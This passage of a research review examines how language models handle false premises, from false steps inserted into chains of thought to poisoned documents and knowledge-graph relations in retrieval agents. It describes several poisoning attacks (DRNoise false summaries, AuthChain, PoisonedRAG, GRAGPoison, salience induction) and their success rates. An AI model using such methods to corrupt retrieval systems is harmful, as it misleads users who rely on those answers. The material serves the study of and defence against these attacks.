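In the first stage of TRACK, the researchers split a question into the facts it requires and ask the model about each one ten times. They count a fact as known if the most common response is correct. In the second stage, the model answers the full question twice, once from the question alone and once with the missing facts added to the prompt.

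The test has 500 questions in each of three domains. WIKI questions require the model to link facts from Wikidata, for example to find the birthplace of the current British prime minister's spouse. CODE problems require the current version of a programming library, whose functions may have changed since the model was trained. MATH problems depend on intermediate results that the model may get wrong. A question needs between four and five facts on average.

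The researchers record whether the answer is correct, whether the written reasoning contains every required fact, and whether both are true. The table gives the share of questions that met both conditions, before and after they added the missing facts:

| Model | WIKI | CODE | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
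| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

On WIKI, the Qwen and GPT models used the updates well, but Llama hardly benefited. Gains on CODE and MATH were small for nearly every model, partly because the models already knew more of the required facts. Using the facts also did not guarantee a working program. The reasoning model o4-mini included every required fact in 77.0% of CODE problems, but it both included them and wrote a working program in only 40.6%.

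The paper reports that supplying true facts can make answers worse, but most of the declines are within the margin of error. One of the clearest declines is on CODE, where Qwen-3 8B solved 39.7% of the problems without the facts and 32.1% with the facts and longer reasoning. It solved 40.6% with the facts but without longer reasoning, so the facts alone did not cause the decline.

A lower score on the strict combined measure doesn't always mean worse answers. With the added facts and longer reasoning, Qwen-3 1.7B answered 75.6% of the MATH problems correctly, up from 58.6%. But its score on the combined measure fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, because its written reasoning included all the required facts much less often.

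Irrelevant updates did more damage. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen-3 1.7B the missing facts for all 500 WIKI questions at once, its score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%.

### Gullible or stubborn?

Language models in the equations study accepted false information about problems they could solve, yet some models in TRACK kept making mistakes after being given the right facts. Llama-3.2-11B did both. Wrong equations cut its accuracy by 50 points, but correct facts raised its WIKI score by less than one point.

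The equations study also contains evidence that models sometimes keep to their usual answers when told to accept a different premise. In one version, the prompt told the models to follow the user's equations even if they were wrong. This can be a reasonable request, since in octal arithmetic, for instance, 7 + 1 is written as 10. The models followed the equations in only 37.75% of responses, no more than they had without the instruction, and GPT-4o-mini still gave the ordinary answer 82.5% of the time. In the news study, about 8% of the errors on ordinary questions came from chatbots that had found the right evidence but overrode it.

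A model can appear to ignore true updates and accept false premises even if it treats both the same way. Suppose it uses each fact in the prompt independently with a probability of 0.5, and a question depends on four of them. If all four are true updates that the model needs, it uses all of them only 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. If all four are false and using any one would spoil the answer, the answer is wrong 1 − 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 94%. This is only an illustration, since real facts aren't independent and a model can recover from an error. Still, a study of false premises can't be compared directly with a study of true updates unless both require the same number of facts.

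Models, even small ones, also differ in how readily they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about things that don't exist, to a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69% of them, while comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13%.

### Wording, plausibility and the chance to check

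The effect of wording is the clearest, because Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi tested the same claims at different strengths. The models with reasoning left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged on average, but 37% to 70% when the prompt demanded an article with citations. Stronger wording also made the models agree more often with true claims, so they seem to have been responding more to the user's insistence than to the evidence. However, the test counts a one-sided article as agreement, even though the model may be following the instruction without accepting the claim.

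There is less direct evidence about plausibility. BrokenArXiv originally used true results that a model had altered to make them false. Since August 2026, it has used claims that earlier researchers proposed or left open and that a new paper has refuted. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the original version but identified fewer than half of the new claims as false. The new claims are probably more plausible, since some are conjectures that mathematicians took seriously, but they may also be harder to disprove. The equations study found no significant link between how reliably a model solved a question and how much accuracy it lost when the researchers added wrong equations.

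It also matters whether the model can check the premise using the question itself. A wrong equation may conflict with the numbers in the question, and a proof of a false theorem will fail at some step. A question that mentions "the Eiffel Tower in Rome" gives the model nothing to check the location against, so it has to rely on its memory or a search. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that this is why reasoning helps less with facts than with mathematics, where a model gets clearer signs that it should revise.

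But models often fail to check a premise even when they can. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used questions about photographs, and some questions described the picture wrongly. Most of these errors were visible in the photograph, yet four open models judged the premise correctly in only 62% to 76% of questions. The researchers then trained the best of the four to analyse the premise before answering, and rewarded it for sound reasoning as well as correct answers. Its score rose from 75.9% to 79.5%.

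## False steps inserted into a chain of thought

A model that reasons in writing can supply its own false premise. Suppose it is planning a trip and writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as one of its steps. It generates each step from the question and everything written so far, so the next sentence may well be "The ticket sellers speak Italian". For a question *x*, steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and an answer *a*, the probability of the whole response is

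*P*(*r*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) × … × *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

A false *r*₁ appears in every later factor. The model can't delete it, because it only adds text at the end. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring, in which early information influences later reasoning too much.

But a written step also stays in the context, where the model can later check it against the question or facts it learned in training. If the model then adds "Wait, the tower is in Paris", the chain contains both claims, and the rest of the reasoning can follow either one.

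### Finding an error in a finished chain

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that language models struggled to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct the answer once told where the mistake was. In their test set, BIG-Bench Mistake, models have to find the first wrong step in chains from five tasks, such as the Dyck task, which involves closing a string of brackets in the right order.

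Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the test on newer models. Of the four below, all but GPT-4 had training in reasoning at length before answering:

| Task | GPT-4 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck (closing brackets) | 17.1% | 35.8% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 25.0% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
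| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 78.3% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 86.8% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 29.2% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for the best of these models, although o3 still failed on about a third of the word-sorting chains. Training in long reasoning doesn't guarantee the skill. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did worse than GPT-4 on two tasks, though GPT-4 was helped by a few worked examples in its prompt.

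In this test, the prompt tells the model to look for a mistake, but in ordinary use a model has to start checking without being told that anything is wrong.

### Recovery from a single false step

To test that, von Recum and colleagues changed models' reasoning partway through. They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and chose 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had answered correctly. For each problem, they took the model's own chain of thought and cut it off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They then changed the text just before the cut and had the same model continue from there eight times. This produced about 2.9 million chains.

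The researchers changed the chain of thought in seven ways. The two harmless changes were a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two others added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The last three were meant to mislead: a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

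The wrong step and the invented fact are the closest to a false premise. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer when the change came 10% of the way through, averaged over the nine models:

| Problems | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Science | 88.6% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Logic | 93.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

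A false claim lowered average accuracy by about two points at most compared with a correct step, which is the fair baseline. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was more vulnerable. On logic problems, it scored 64.6% after a correct step, 59.6% after an invented fact and 56.9% after a wrong step. QwQ-32B scored above 99% in all three cases.

Models did worse on average when the change came early. In mathematics, accuracy was 95.3% when a wrong step came 10% of the way through the chain and 98.1% when it came 90% of the way through. But accuracy after a correct step rose by almost as much, from 96.0% to 98.5%, so most of the difference probably reflects how much of the problem was left to solve. For the smallest model on logic problems, a wrong step lowered accuracy slightly more when it came late, by 10 percentage points at the 90% mark and 8 at the 10% mark.

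Repeated errors lowered accuracy more in weaker models. In one test on the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Going from one wrong step to five lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.1%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 95.0% to 88.1%, and the smallest model from 63.4% to 45.6%.

These results come from favourable conditions, because every model had already solved every problem and so had a route to the answer that didn't need the inserted claim. A model could also check the claim against the problem. One problem asks for a two-digit number which, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original number. The inserted claim was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite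 right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

Some of the steps labelled as wrong may also have been correct. The paper's example, for the same problem, correctly states that putting a 5 in front gives 500 plus the number, and that the result is 12 less than nine times the number. If other steps labelled as wrong were also correct, the scores overstate how well the models recover.

### Doubt and the cost of recovery

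Models often wrote "wait" or "let me check" just after a change. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unchanged chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose after every kind of change except the paraphrase, rose most after noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that ended in the right answer.

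Paraphrasing, by contrast, left fewer expressions of doubt in the chains, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Accuracy usually fell too. On science problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 55.5% after an early paraphrase, compared with 79.8% after a correct step.

The paper concludes that doubt is central to recovery, but the paraphrasing results are weak evidence for that. Paraphrasing also shortened the chains of seven of the nine models by 22% to 62%, so the models may have done worse because they reasoned less. The smallest model improved on logic problems, scoring 72.8% after an early paraphrase compared with 64.6% after a correct step. A larger model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the reasoning easier to follow.

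Adding the word "Wait" straight after a change is a more direct test. Von Recum and colleagues did this on the logic problems and measured the share of cases in which most of a model's eight continuations were right. After an unrelated opening at the 10% point, "Wait" raised that share by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step or an invented fact, it added only about one point, partly because most models already recovered from those without it. The unrelated opening left more room for improvement. After it, EXAONE-Deep-32B, which coped well with false claims, solved only 41.0% of the logic problems.

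Recovery can also make the chain much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 218% to 239% on average, depending on its position. False claims added less. The median model wrote 16% more after a wrong step and 20% more after an invented fact. The averages for false claims were higher, at 41% to 83%, mainly because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times its usual amount after almost any change, including a correct step. A user who sees only the final answer would still wait and pay for the extra reasoning.

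### Longer false openings

Models recover much less well from a long line of inserted reasoning than from a single inserted step. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming problems.

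Some of the inserted texts were complete attempts by a weaker model that ended in a wrong answer. Others solved a slightly different problem. For example, the problem was to evaluate a polynomial at 8, but the inserted text evaluated a different polynomial at 6. Such a text starts from a false premise about the question, but every later step can be valid.

Full-length texts of both kinds greatly reduced accuracy. Across all kinds of text in the study, the largest drop was 92% of a model's normal accuracy. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for these two kinds, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed the scores by only −5 to +2 points.

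Models could recognize a bad line of reasoning and still fail to recover from it. The larger models were almost always correct when Yang and colleagues showed them a text that solved an unrelated problem and asked whether it addressed the right question. They still followed the same kind of text when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short texts of this kind. In 29 of them, the model's checks covered only the steps within the wrong line of reasoning and missed that it was solving the wrong problem.

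Von Recum and colleagues argue that this setup is less realistic than theirs because the inserted text doesn't come from the model's own chain. It is also harder for the model, which has no correct work of its own to return to. In the full-length versions, the inserted text also already contains a final answer. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model may notice one false sentence among its own correct steps and still accept a whole argument built on a false premise.

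A single false step can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that does little checking. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. When one equation was wrong, such as 9 × 4 = 15, the accuracy of small models fell by 50–60%, while larger models lost much less. In another version, they left the correct equation in place and added a sentence after it saying that the problem's author believed a different result. Small models then lost only about 10%.

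A false value may therefore do more harm when it replaces the true one than when both are present. But the second version also attributed the error to someone else, and some of the errors were absurd, such as ¾ × 4,000 = −8,528, which could have made them easier to ignore.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) runs a more natural test, using mistakes that the models made themselves on 131 mathematics questions they sometimes got wrong. It cuts a model's wrong chain at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and has the model continue 32 times from each point to measure how its chance of answering correctly falls as more of the wrong chain is kept. The paper also trains models to recover from these mistakes by having them continue from the openings of failed chains.

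### Wrong facts in four-hop questions

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that depend partly on remembered facts, which a model can't work out again as it can a calculation. The paper measures what happens when models get some of these facts wrong on their own, rather than when researchers insert false premises.

The test has 967 questions, each of which needs four linked answers, including at least one calculation. One question asks which Irish political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, without naming the country or the number. To answer it, a model has to work out that:

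1. Bernard Shaw wrote the play *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. There are 35 ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

In the main version, the model chooses the final answer from four options. Gu and colleagues also asked about each hop separately and grouped the full questions by how many of those hops a model got wrong. When a model got all four hops right, it still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning added 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each wrong hop, and with three wrong hops written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Written reasoning therefore helps a model combine facts it has but doesn't supply missing ones. Questions with three wrong hops may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the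 decline.

Gu and colleagues then measured how much earlier errors affect the last hop. When models answered directly, they got the last hop wrong 28.3% of the time if they had the correct answers to the earlier hops, and 33.0% of the time if they had to use their own. Most failures at the last hop would therefore have happened without any earlier error. Written reasoning lowered the error rate at every hop, but errors still built up towards the end.

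An increase of 4.7 points is small given how often models get an earlier hop wrong. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 got each of the first three hops right about 86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get at least one of the three wrong in about 37% of questions. The comparison is rough because the 4.7 points are an average over several models, but it suggests that many final answers are correct despite a wrong hop.

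A model can answer the question about *Candida* correctly despite a false step. If it attributes the play to Oscar Wilde, it still arrives at Ireland, because Wilde was Irish too. If it counts 36 committees instead of 35, it looks for a party founded in 1932. None of the four options was founded that year, but Fine Gael, founded in 1933, is the closest. A model that has lost track of the reasoning still has a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

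A correct final answer is poor evidence that the earlier steps were true, and a wrong answer can have causes other than a particular false step. Omanic and the experiments with inserted steps measure accuracy but not how far a false step spreads, because they don't count how often wrong answers match the one the false step implies.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

On Omanic, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 55% to 73%. It didn't help R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which scored 76% when told to answer directly and 73% when told to reason step by step, perhaps because its training had already taught it to reason before answering.

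The gains make sense given how models look up facts internally. A model that identifies the first fact only in its later layers may be unable to look up the second. Once it has written the first fact down, it can process that fact again from the first layer and then do the second lookup. This should work as well for a false fact as for a true one.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a false premise can therefore spread to further conclusions in more ways, but the model also has more chances to reject it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the model has something to check the premise against. A model with a false fact in its weights may find the same false fact when it checks its memory. A tester could compare the two effects by giving a model the same false fact with and without written reasoning and counting the conclusions that change.

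A written chain can also give a false account of where a premise came from. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes experiments that plant a concept inside a model without adding it to the prompt. In one case, the user asked R1-Qwen-7B for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the concept "antibiotic". Even when they warned the model about the true topic, it wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked for a quark and then "corrected themselves and said antibiotics". It then wrote a haiku about antibiotics.

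In other cases, the model presented the planted topic as the original request and the true topic as the correction, but still wrote about the planted topic. According to the paper, the planted concept starts the false account, and the model then builds on it over hundreds of tokens of ordinary-looking text. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so someone who read only the chain could mistake the planted topic for the user's request. Comparing the chain with the user's actual message would expose the error.

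## False documents and graph entries in systems that search before answering

A system that searches for documents can check a premise against sources outside its own memory. But the documents can also supply the false premise, and a system that searches more than once may then base its next search on it.

### How a wrong entity becomes the next query

The simplest RAG systems search only once, which can fail on multi-hop questions. Bao and Shi (2026), in *IndexRAG*, give the example "Where was the director of the film Aylwin born?" One document names Henry Edwards as the director, and another gives his birthplace as Weston-super-Mare. A single search may miss the second document because the question doesn't mention Edwards.

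Research agents get around this by searching repeatedly. The model writes a query, reads the documents that come back, infers the fact it needs next and puts that fact into a new query. It repeats these steps until it outputs an answer instead of another query. In the film example, it would find the director's name, Edwards, and then search for where Edwards was born.

Suppose someone asks an agent that searches before answering which river runs past the Eiffel Tower, and its first search returns a false document that places the tower in Rome. The agent then searches for Rome's river, finds accurate documents about the Tiber, and gives the wrong answer, although only one of the documents it used was false. Whoever wrote that document didn't have to mention a river, because the agent's second search supplied that information.

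Another search can also undo the error, for example by returning a page that places the tower in Paris. The outcome depends on whether the agent searches long enough to find the conflict and on how it responds.

### One false summary among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026), a paper from July 2026, describes a paired test of how agents handle such conflicts. The test, called DRNoise, has 100 tasks. One asks which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no single document states this. An agent has to work it out from records, and it can do so by two routes:

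- A vendor directory links each supplier's name to a code, and certification and shipment records show which code meets both conditions.
- A table of payment accounts links each name to an account number, and a separate set of payment, certification and gate records leads to the same supplier.

For the other half of the pair, the researchers add one document and leave everything else in place. In this example, the document is a short trade-magazine review that says a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, meets both conditions, which the records contradict.

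The researchers wrote 1,650 true records and one false summary for each of 100 tasks, then added them to a fixed collection of background documents. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and an agent had up to 100 rounds of searching.

Besides accuracy, the paper reports *conditional deference*. Among the tasks that a model solved without the false summary, this is the share that it answered with the false value once the summary was there. If *C* is the set of tasks solved without the summary and *D* is the set answered with the false value when it is present, then

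conditional deference = |*C* ∩ *D*| / |*C*|

The results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy without the false summary | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A single false summary among thousands of documents lowered the four stronger models' scores by 66 to 88 percentage points. Most of the answers that went from right to wrong matched the false value in the summary exactly, so the summary did more than make the tasks harder. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 7 points, but it had solved so few tasks to begin with that the small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

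The researchers studied one pair of GPT-5.4 runs in detail. The model solved 81 tasks without the false summaries. With them, it still solved 12 of those 81, gave the false value on 68 and made a different error on one. It also gave the false value on all 19 tasks it had failed without them.

Ten of the 100 tasks are yes-or-no questions, so any wrong answer to them matches the false one. Among the other 90, GPT-5.4 still switched to the false value on at least 62 of the 71 it had solved. The ten tasks that require joining facts across tables are the closest to the multi-hop questions in earlier sections. GPT-5.4 solved all ten without the false summary and none with it, while Gemini's total fell from nine to three.

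The effect also appeared in MiroFlow, a different research agent, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. When the search matched keywords instead of meaning, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false summaries, and it switched to the false value on all 23 when the summaries were added.

### Agents stopped searching sooner

With the false summary present, GPT-5.4 still found true records in all 100 tasks, but it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved every record of at least one route in 16 tasks instead of 45. It switched to the false value in 68 tasks, and in 10 of those it had retrieved a complete route.

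An incomplete route doesn't always mean that the agent had too little evidence. Without the false summaries, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks while retrieving a complete route in only 45, so it could often manage with part of a route or a mixture of both. The researchers therefore read three of the failed runs to see what evidence the agent had when it answered:

- **It stopped too soon.** In a task about a code name, the agent searched twice and answered. The records it had found fitted both the true and the false name. In the paired run without the false summary, it searched four times and got the answer right.
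- **It had evidence against the false answer.** Another task asked for a branch whose battery was online in June. One of the retrieved records listed the battery at the falsely named branch as under maintenance, but the agent chose that branch anyway.
- **It had evidence for the right answer too.** In a task about suppliers, the records showed that the falsely named company had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30, and that another company met every condition. The agent searched nine times, four more than in the paired run, and still gave the false answer.

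The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how common each one is.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the need to search by putting all the true records in the prompt. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks, and it still solved 91 when they added the false summary. Since only nine tasks were left unsolved, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks where it had earlier switched to the false value. The model can therefore usually give the records more weight than the summary when it has all of them. But supplying the records also changes the task in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that stopping the search early caused those failures.

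The researchers also replaced one of the two routes with a report that stated the true answer directly. With this report and the false summary both in the collection, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks, up from 12. Conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The false summary evidently had more influence when it was the only document that answered the question directly.

### How a small chance of stopping adds up

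*DRNOISE* shows mathematically how an agent can always answer correctly without a false document but usually answer incorrectly with one. Suppose an agent has read a false answer and needs *m* more searches to disprove it. Before each search, it stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. Otherwise it searches and always finds the next record it needs. Once it has all the records, it always answers correctly.

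To reach the right answer, the agent has to continue *m* times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. The probability of the false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If the agent has a 0.2 chance of stopping early at each point and five searches to go, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. With a stopping chance of 0.05, the probability would be about 0.23. Without the false document, the same agent never stops early and gets every task right, so a test on clean documents would not reveal the problem.

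Allowing more searches doesn't help, because the agent stops by choice. It does worse still if its searches sometimes find nothing useful. A more general version of the result gives each search a probability *p* of finding the next record. With no limit on the number of searches, the agent then completes the check with probability

((1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*))^*m*

For *s* = 0.2, *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, this is (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, so the chance of the false answer is about 87%.

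The researchers did not estimate *s*, *p* or *m* for any real model, so the formulas describe what could happen but don't explain the measured scores. The researchers also assumed that the agent drops the false answer once it has disproved it, which GPT-5.4 failed to do in two of the three runs described above.

### Instructions to verify, and the look of the source

If agents stop too early, telling them to keep checking should help. The researchers tried three additions to GPT-5.4's prompt:

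| Addition to the prompt | Tasks solved with the false summary | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Check the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69.1% |
| Don't trust an answer stated in a summary, and follow the records if they conflict with it | 67 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records, and follow the records if a summary conflicts with them | 64 | 21.0% |

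The general instruction helped only a little. The two instructions that helped most describe the kind of document the researchers had added, so they work partly by warning the model about the test. Because the records in DRNoise are always right and the added summary is always wrong, a rule to prefer records can only raise the score. The same rule could cause errors elsewhere, for instance where a summary corrects an outdated record.

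The researchers also varied the apparent source of the false claim. Conditional deference was 54.3% for a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% for the trade-magazine review and 82.7% for an official audit report. The forum post therefore had less influence, but it still changed more than half of the model's earlier correct answers. The audit report was no more convincing than the magazine review.

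### A shortcut to the answer

The false summary in DRNoise gives the final answer, so the agent can accept it without inferring anything from it (a reach of zero hops). DRNoise therefore tests whether an agent will accept a shortcut in place of its own reasoning, more than whether a false intermediate step spreads. A false vendor directory that swapped two suppliers' codes would test spread better, because the agent would have to combine the false code with true certification and shipment records to arrive at the wrong name.

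The researchers also wrote the records used in these tasks for the test, so the model can't check the false summary against facts it remembers. It has this additional way to notice a mistake when questions are about real people and places.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, used real questions to test systems that search only once. Their method, AuthChain, adds a single false document for each question. The system then gives the model the five documents that best match the question. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-hop questions, the outputs of six models contained the false answer 85% to 90% of the time. The averages on two datasets of single-hop questions were 81.5% and 77.8%, so needing several facts didn't protect the models. The scoring can overstate the attack's success, because it also counts outputs that mention the false answer only to reject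 it.

This is again a test of a shortcut, since the added document contains the final answer, but it does show how much the other documents matter. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and replaced the right answer in real documents with a wrong one. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 17.9% of the time when half of the documents were still correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. With more persuasive versions of the false documents, three GPT models gave the wrong answer 43% to 47% of the time even when three quarters of the documents were correct.

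The true documents in that experiment stated the right answer outright, so they could outnumber a false one. Some designs use this advantage by having a model answer from separate groups of documents and then taking a vote among the answers. None of the records in DRNoise contains an answer, so they can't outnumber the false summary. That may be why ordinary-looking summaries did so much damage there.

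### True documents that lead to a wrong hop

An agent can also pick up a false premise when every document is true. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the step where this happens binding, in which the agent chooses which entity fills a gap in its reasoning. One of their examples asks which drug reverses the effect of the active ingredient in Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The correct answer is idarucizumab, which reverses the active ingredient, dabigatran. A document that gives more prominence to warfarin, another blood thinner, can lead an agent to search for how to reverse warfarin and answer "vitamin K", which is correct for warfarin. No document states that Pradaxa contains warfarin, so the false premise comes from the agent's own reading.

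Zhou and colleagues tested this on 144 three-hop questions about companies and medicines, all of which GPT-5.1 had answered correctly by the intended route. They changed how the documents were arranged and worded, using automatic checks to keep the facts the same. GPT-5.1 then searched for a wrong entity in 120 cases (83%) and gave a wrong final answer in 91 (63%). If every wrong answer followed a wrong search, about a quarter of the runs with a wrong search still ended in a correct answer.

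The risk of a wrong binding accumulates over the hops, as does the risk of stopping early. By the paper's calculation, a 30% chance of a wrong binding at each of three hops gives about a 66% chance of at least one. The calculation assumes that the hops are independent and leaves out recovery, so it estimates how often a chain contains an error, not how often the final answer is wrong.

The 83% figure comes from a test whose conditions favoured the attack. For each question, the researchers revised the documents up to six times while watching how GPT-5.1 responded. When they gave the finished documents to four other models, between 48% and 68% of the runs went wrong, depending on the model and the type of agent. The main test also guaranteed that the agent would find the edited documents. With an ordinary search that returned three documents at a time, the rate for GPT-5.1 was 75%.

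Agents were misled 96% of the time when the wrong entity played the same kind of role in the document as the right one, such as two parent companies, and 69% of the time when their roles were quite different. Checking whether the documents supported the agent's claims made almost no difference, leaving the rate at 83%, because there was no false statement to find. Shuffling the sentences, removing the formatting and toning down the wording cut the rate to 15%, which supports the explanation that the presentation caused the errors. The same changes also lowered accuracy on unedited documents from 100% to 94%.

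### A false document found partway through

Other experiments suggest that repeated searching gives some protection. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *KidnapRAG* that an agent can compare a false document with what it has found so far, discard it and search again. They tested several existing attacks on agents built with four openly available models, using multi-hop questions from three datasets. One attack was PoisonedRAG, which writes separate false texts for each question. The researchers added five false documents for every query the agent issued.

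PoisonedRAG produced the intended answer in only 0% to 10% of cases, but the agents' accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model and dataset. On HotpotQA, for example, an agent using Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 44% accuracy but gave the intended answer only 8% of the time. The false documents therefore caused many wrong answers other than the intended one.

These results seem to contradict DRNoise because the false documents were very different. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, the intended answer was a harmful response, which the paper does not reproduce. An agent could ignore that answer as irrelevant or refuse to give it because of its training. In DRNoise, the false document gave a plausible answer to the exact question, and the agents often accepted it and stopped searching. Searching in a loop therefore helps when an agent has a reason to reject what it finds,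 but doesn't protect the agent by itself.

### One false relation can affect several questions

Some RAG systems, including the widely used GraphRAG and LightRAG, build a knowledge graph before anyone asks a question. A language model reads each document, extracts the entities and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the relevant entities and relations and adds their descriptions to the prompt, often with passages from the original documents.

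A false relation in the graph can become an intermediate step in many answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that uses a technique called DLL injection. The answers to "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on that fact. If a false document leads the system to record that Stuxnet uses process hollowing, another technique, both answers can be wrong. The system may then combine the false relation with accurate advice about process hollowing. Reusing a false relation in this way is much closer to a spreading premise than the shortcuts in DRNoise and AuthChain are.

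The attack by Liang and colleagues, GRAGPoison, looks for relations that several questions share and adds false alternatives to them. They tested it on GraphRAG with about 300 multi-hop questions in each of three fields:

| Field | Questions per false relation | False relation appeared in the reasoning | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 3.4 | 81.1% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 3.2 | 82.3% | 75.8% |
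| Cybersecurity | 2.3 | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The number of questions per relation corresponds to *b* in the formula for how quickly errors multiply. It depends on how much the questions overlap, and the researchers built these question sets themselves, so a real collection could give a higher or lower number. The share of wrong answers is close to the share of cases where the false relation appeared, which suggests that the relation usually affected the answer when it appeared. But the count includes all wrong answers, whether or not they followed from the false relation. Answers to a random sample of questions that the attack didn't target stayed the same.

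### Why graphs resist simple false documents

The same systems are harder to mislead with a plain false statement. Liang and colleagues used PoisonedRAG on a system without a graph and on two with one, GraphRAG and LightRAG. The attack's success rate on the geography questions was 71.6% without a graph, 59.3% for GraphRAG and 61.9% for LightRAG. In cybersecurity, the rates were 97.4%, 86.4% and 76.3%, respectively.

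They suggest two reasons. First, when the system builds the graph, the model that extracts the relations may leave out the false claim, or may process it alongside the true one and write an accurate description. Second, when the system looks for evidence, it favours entities with many connections, and an entity that appears only in a false document has few compared with an established one.

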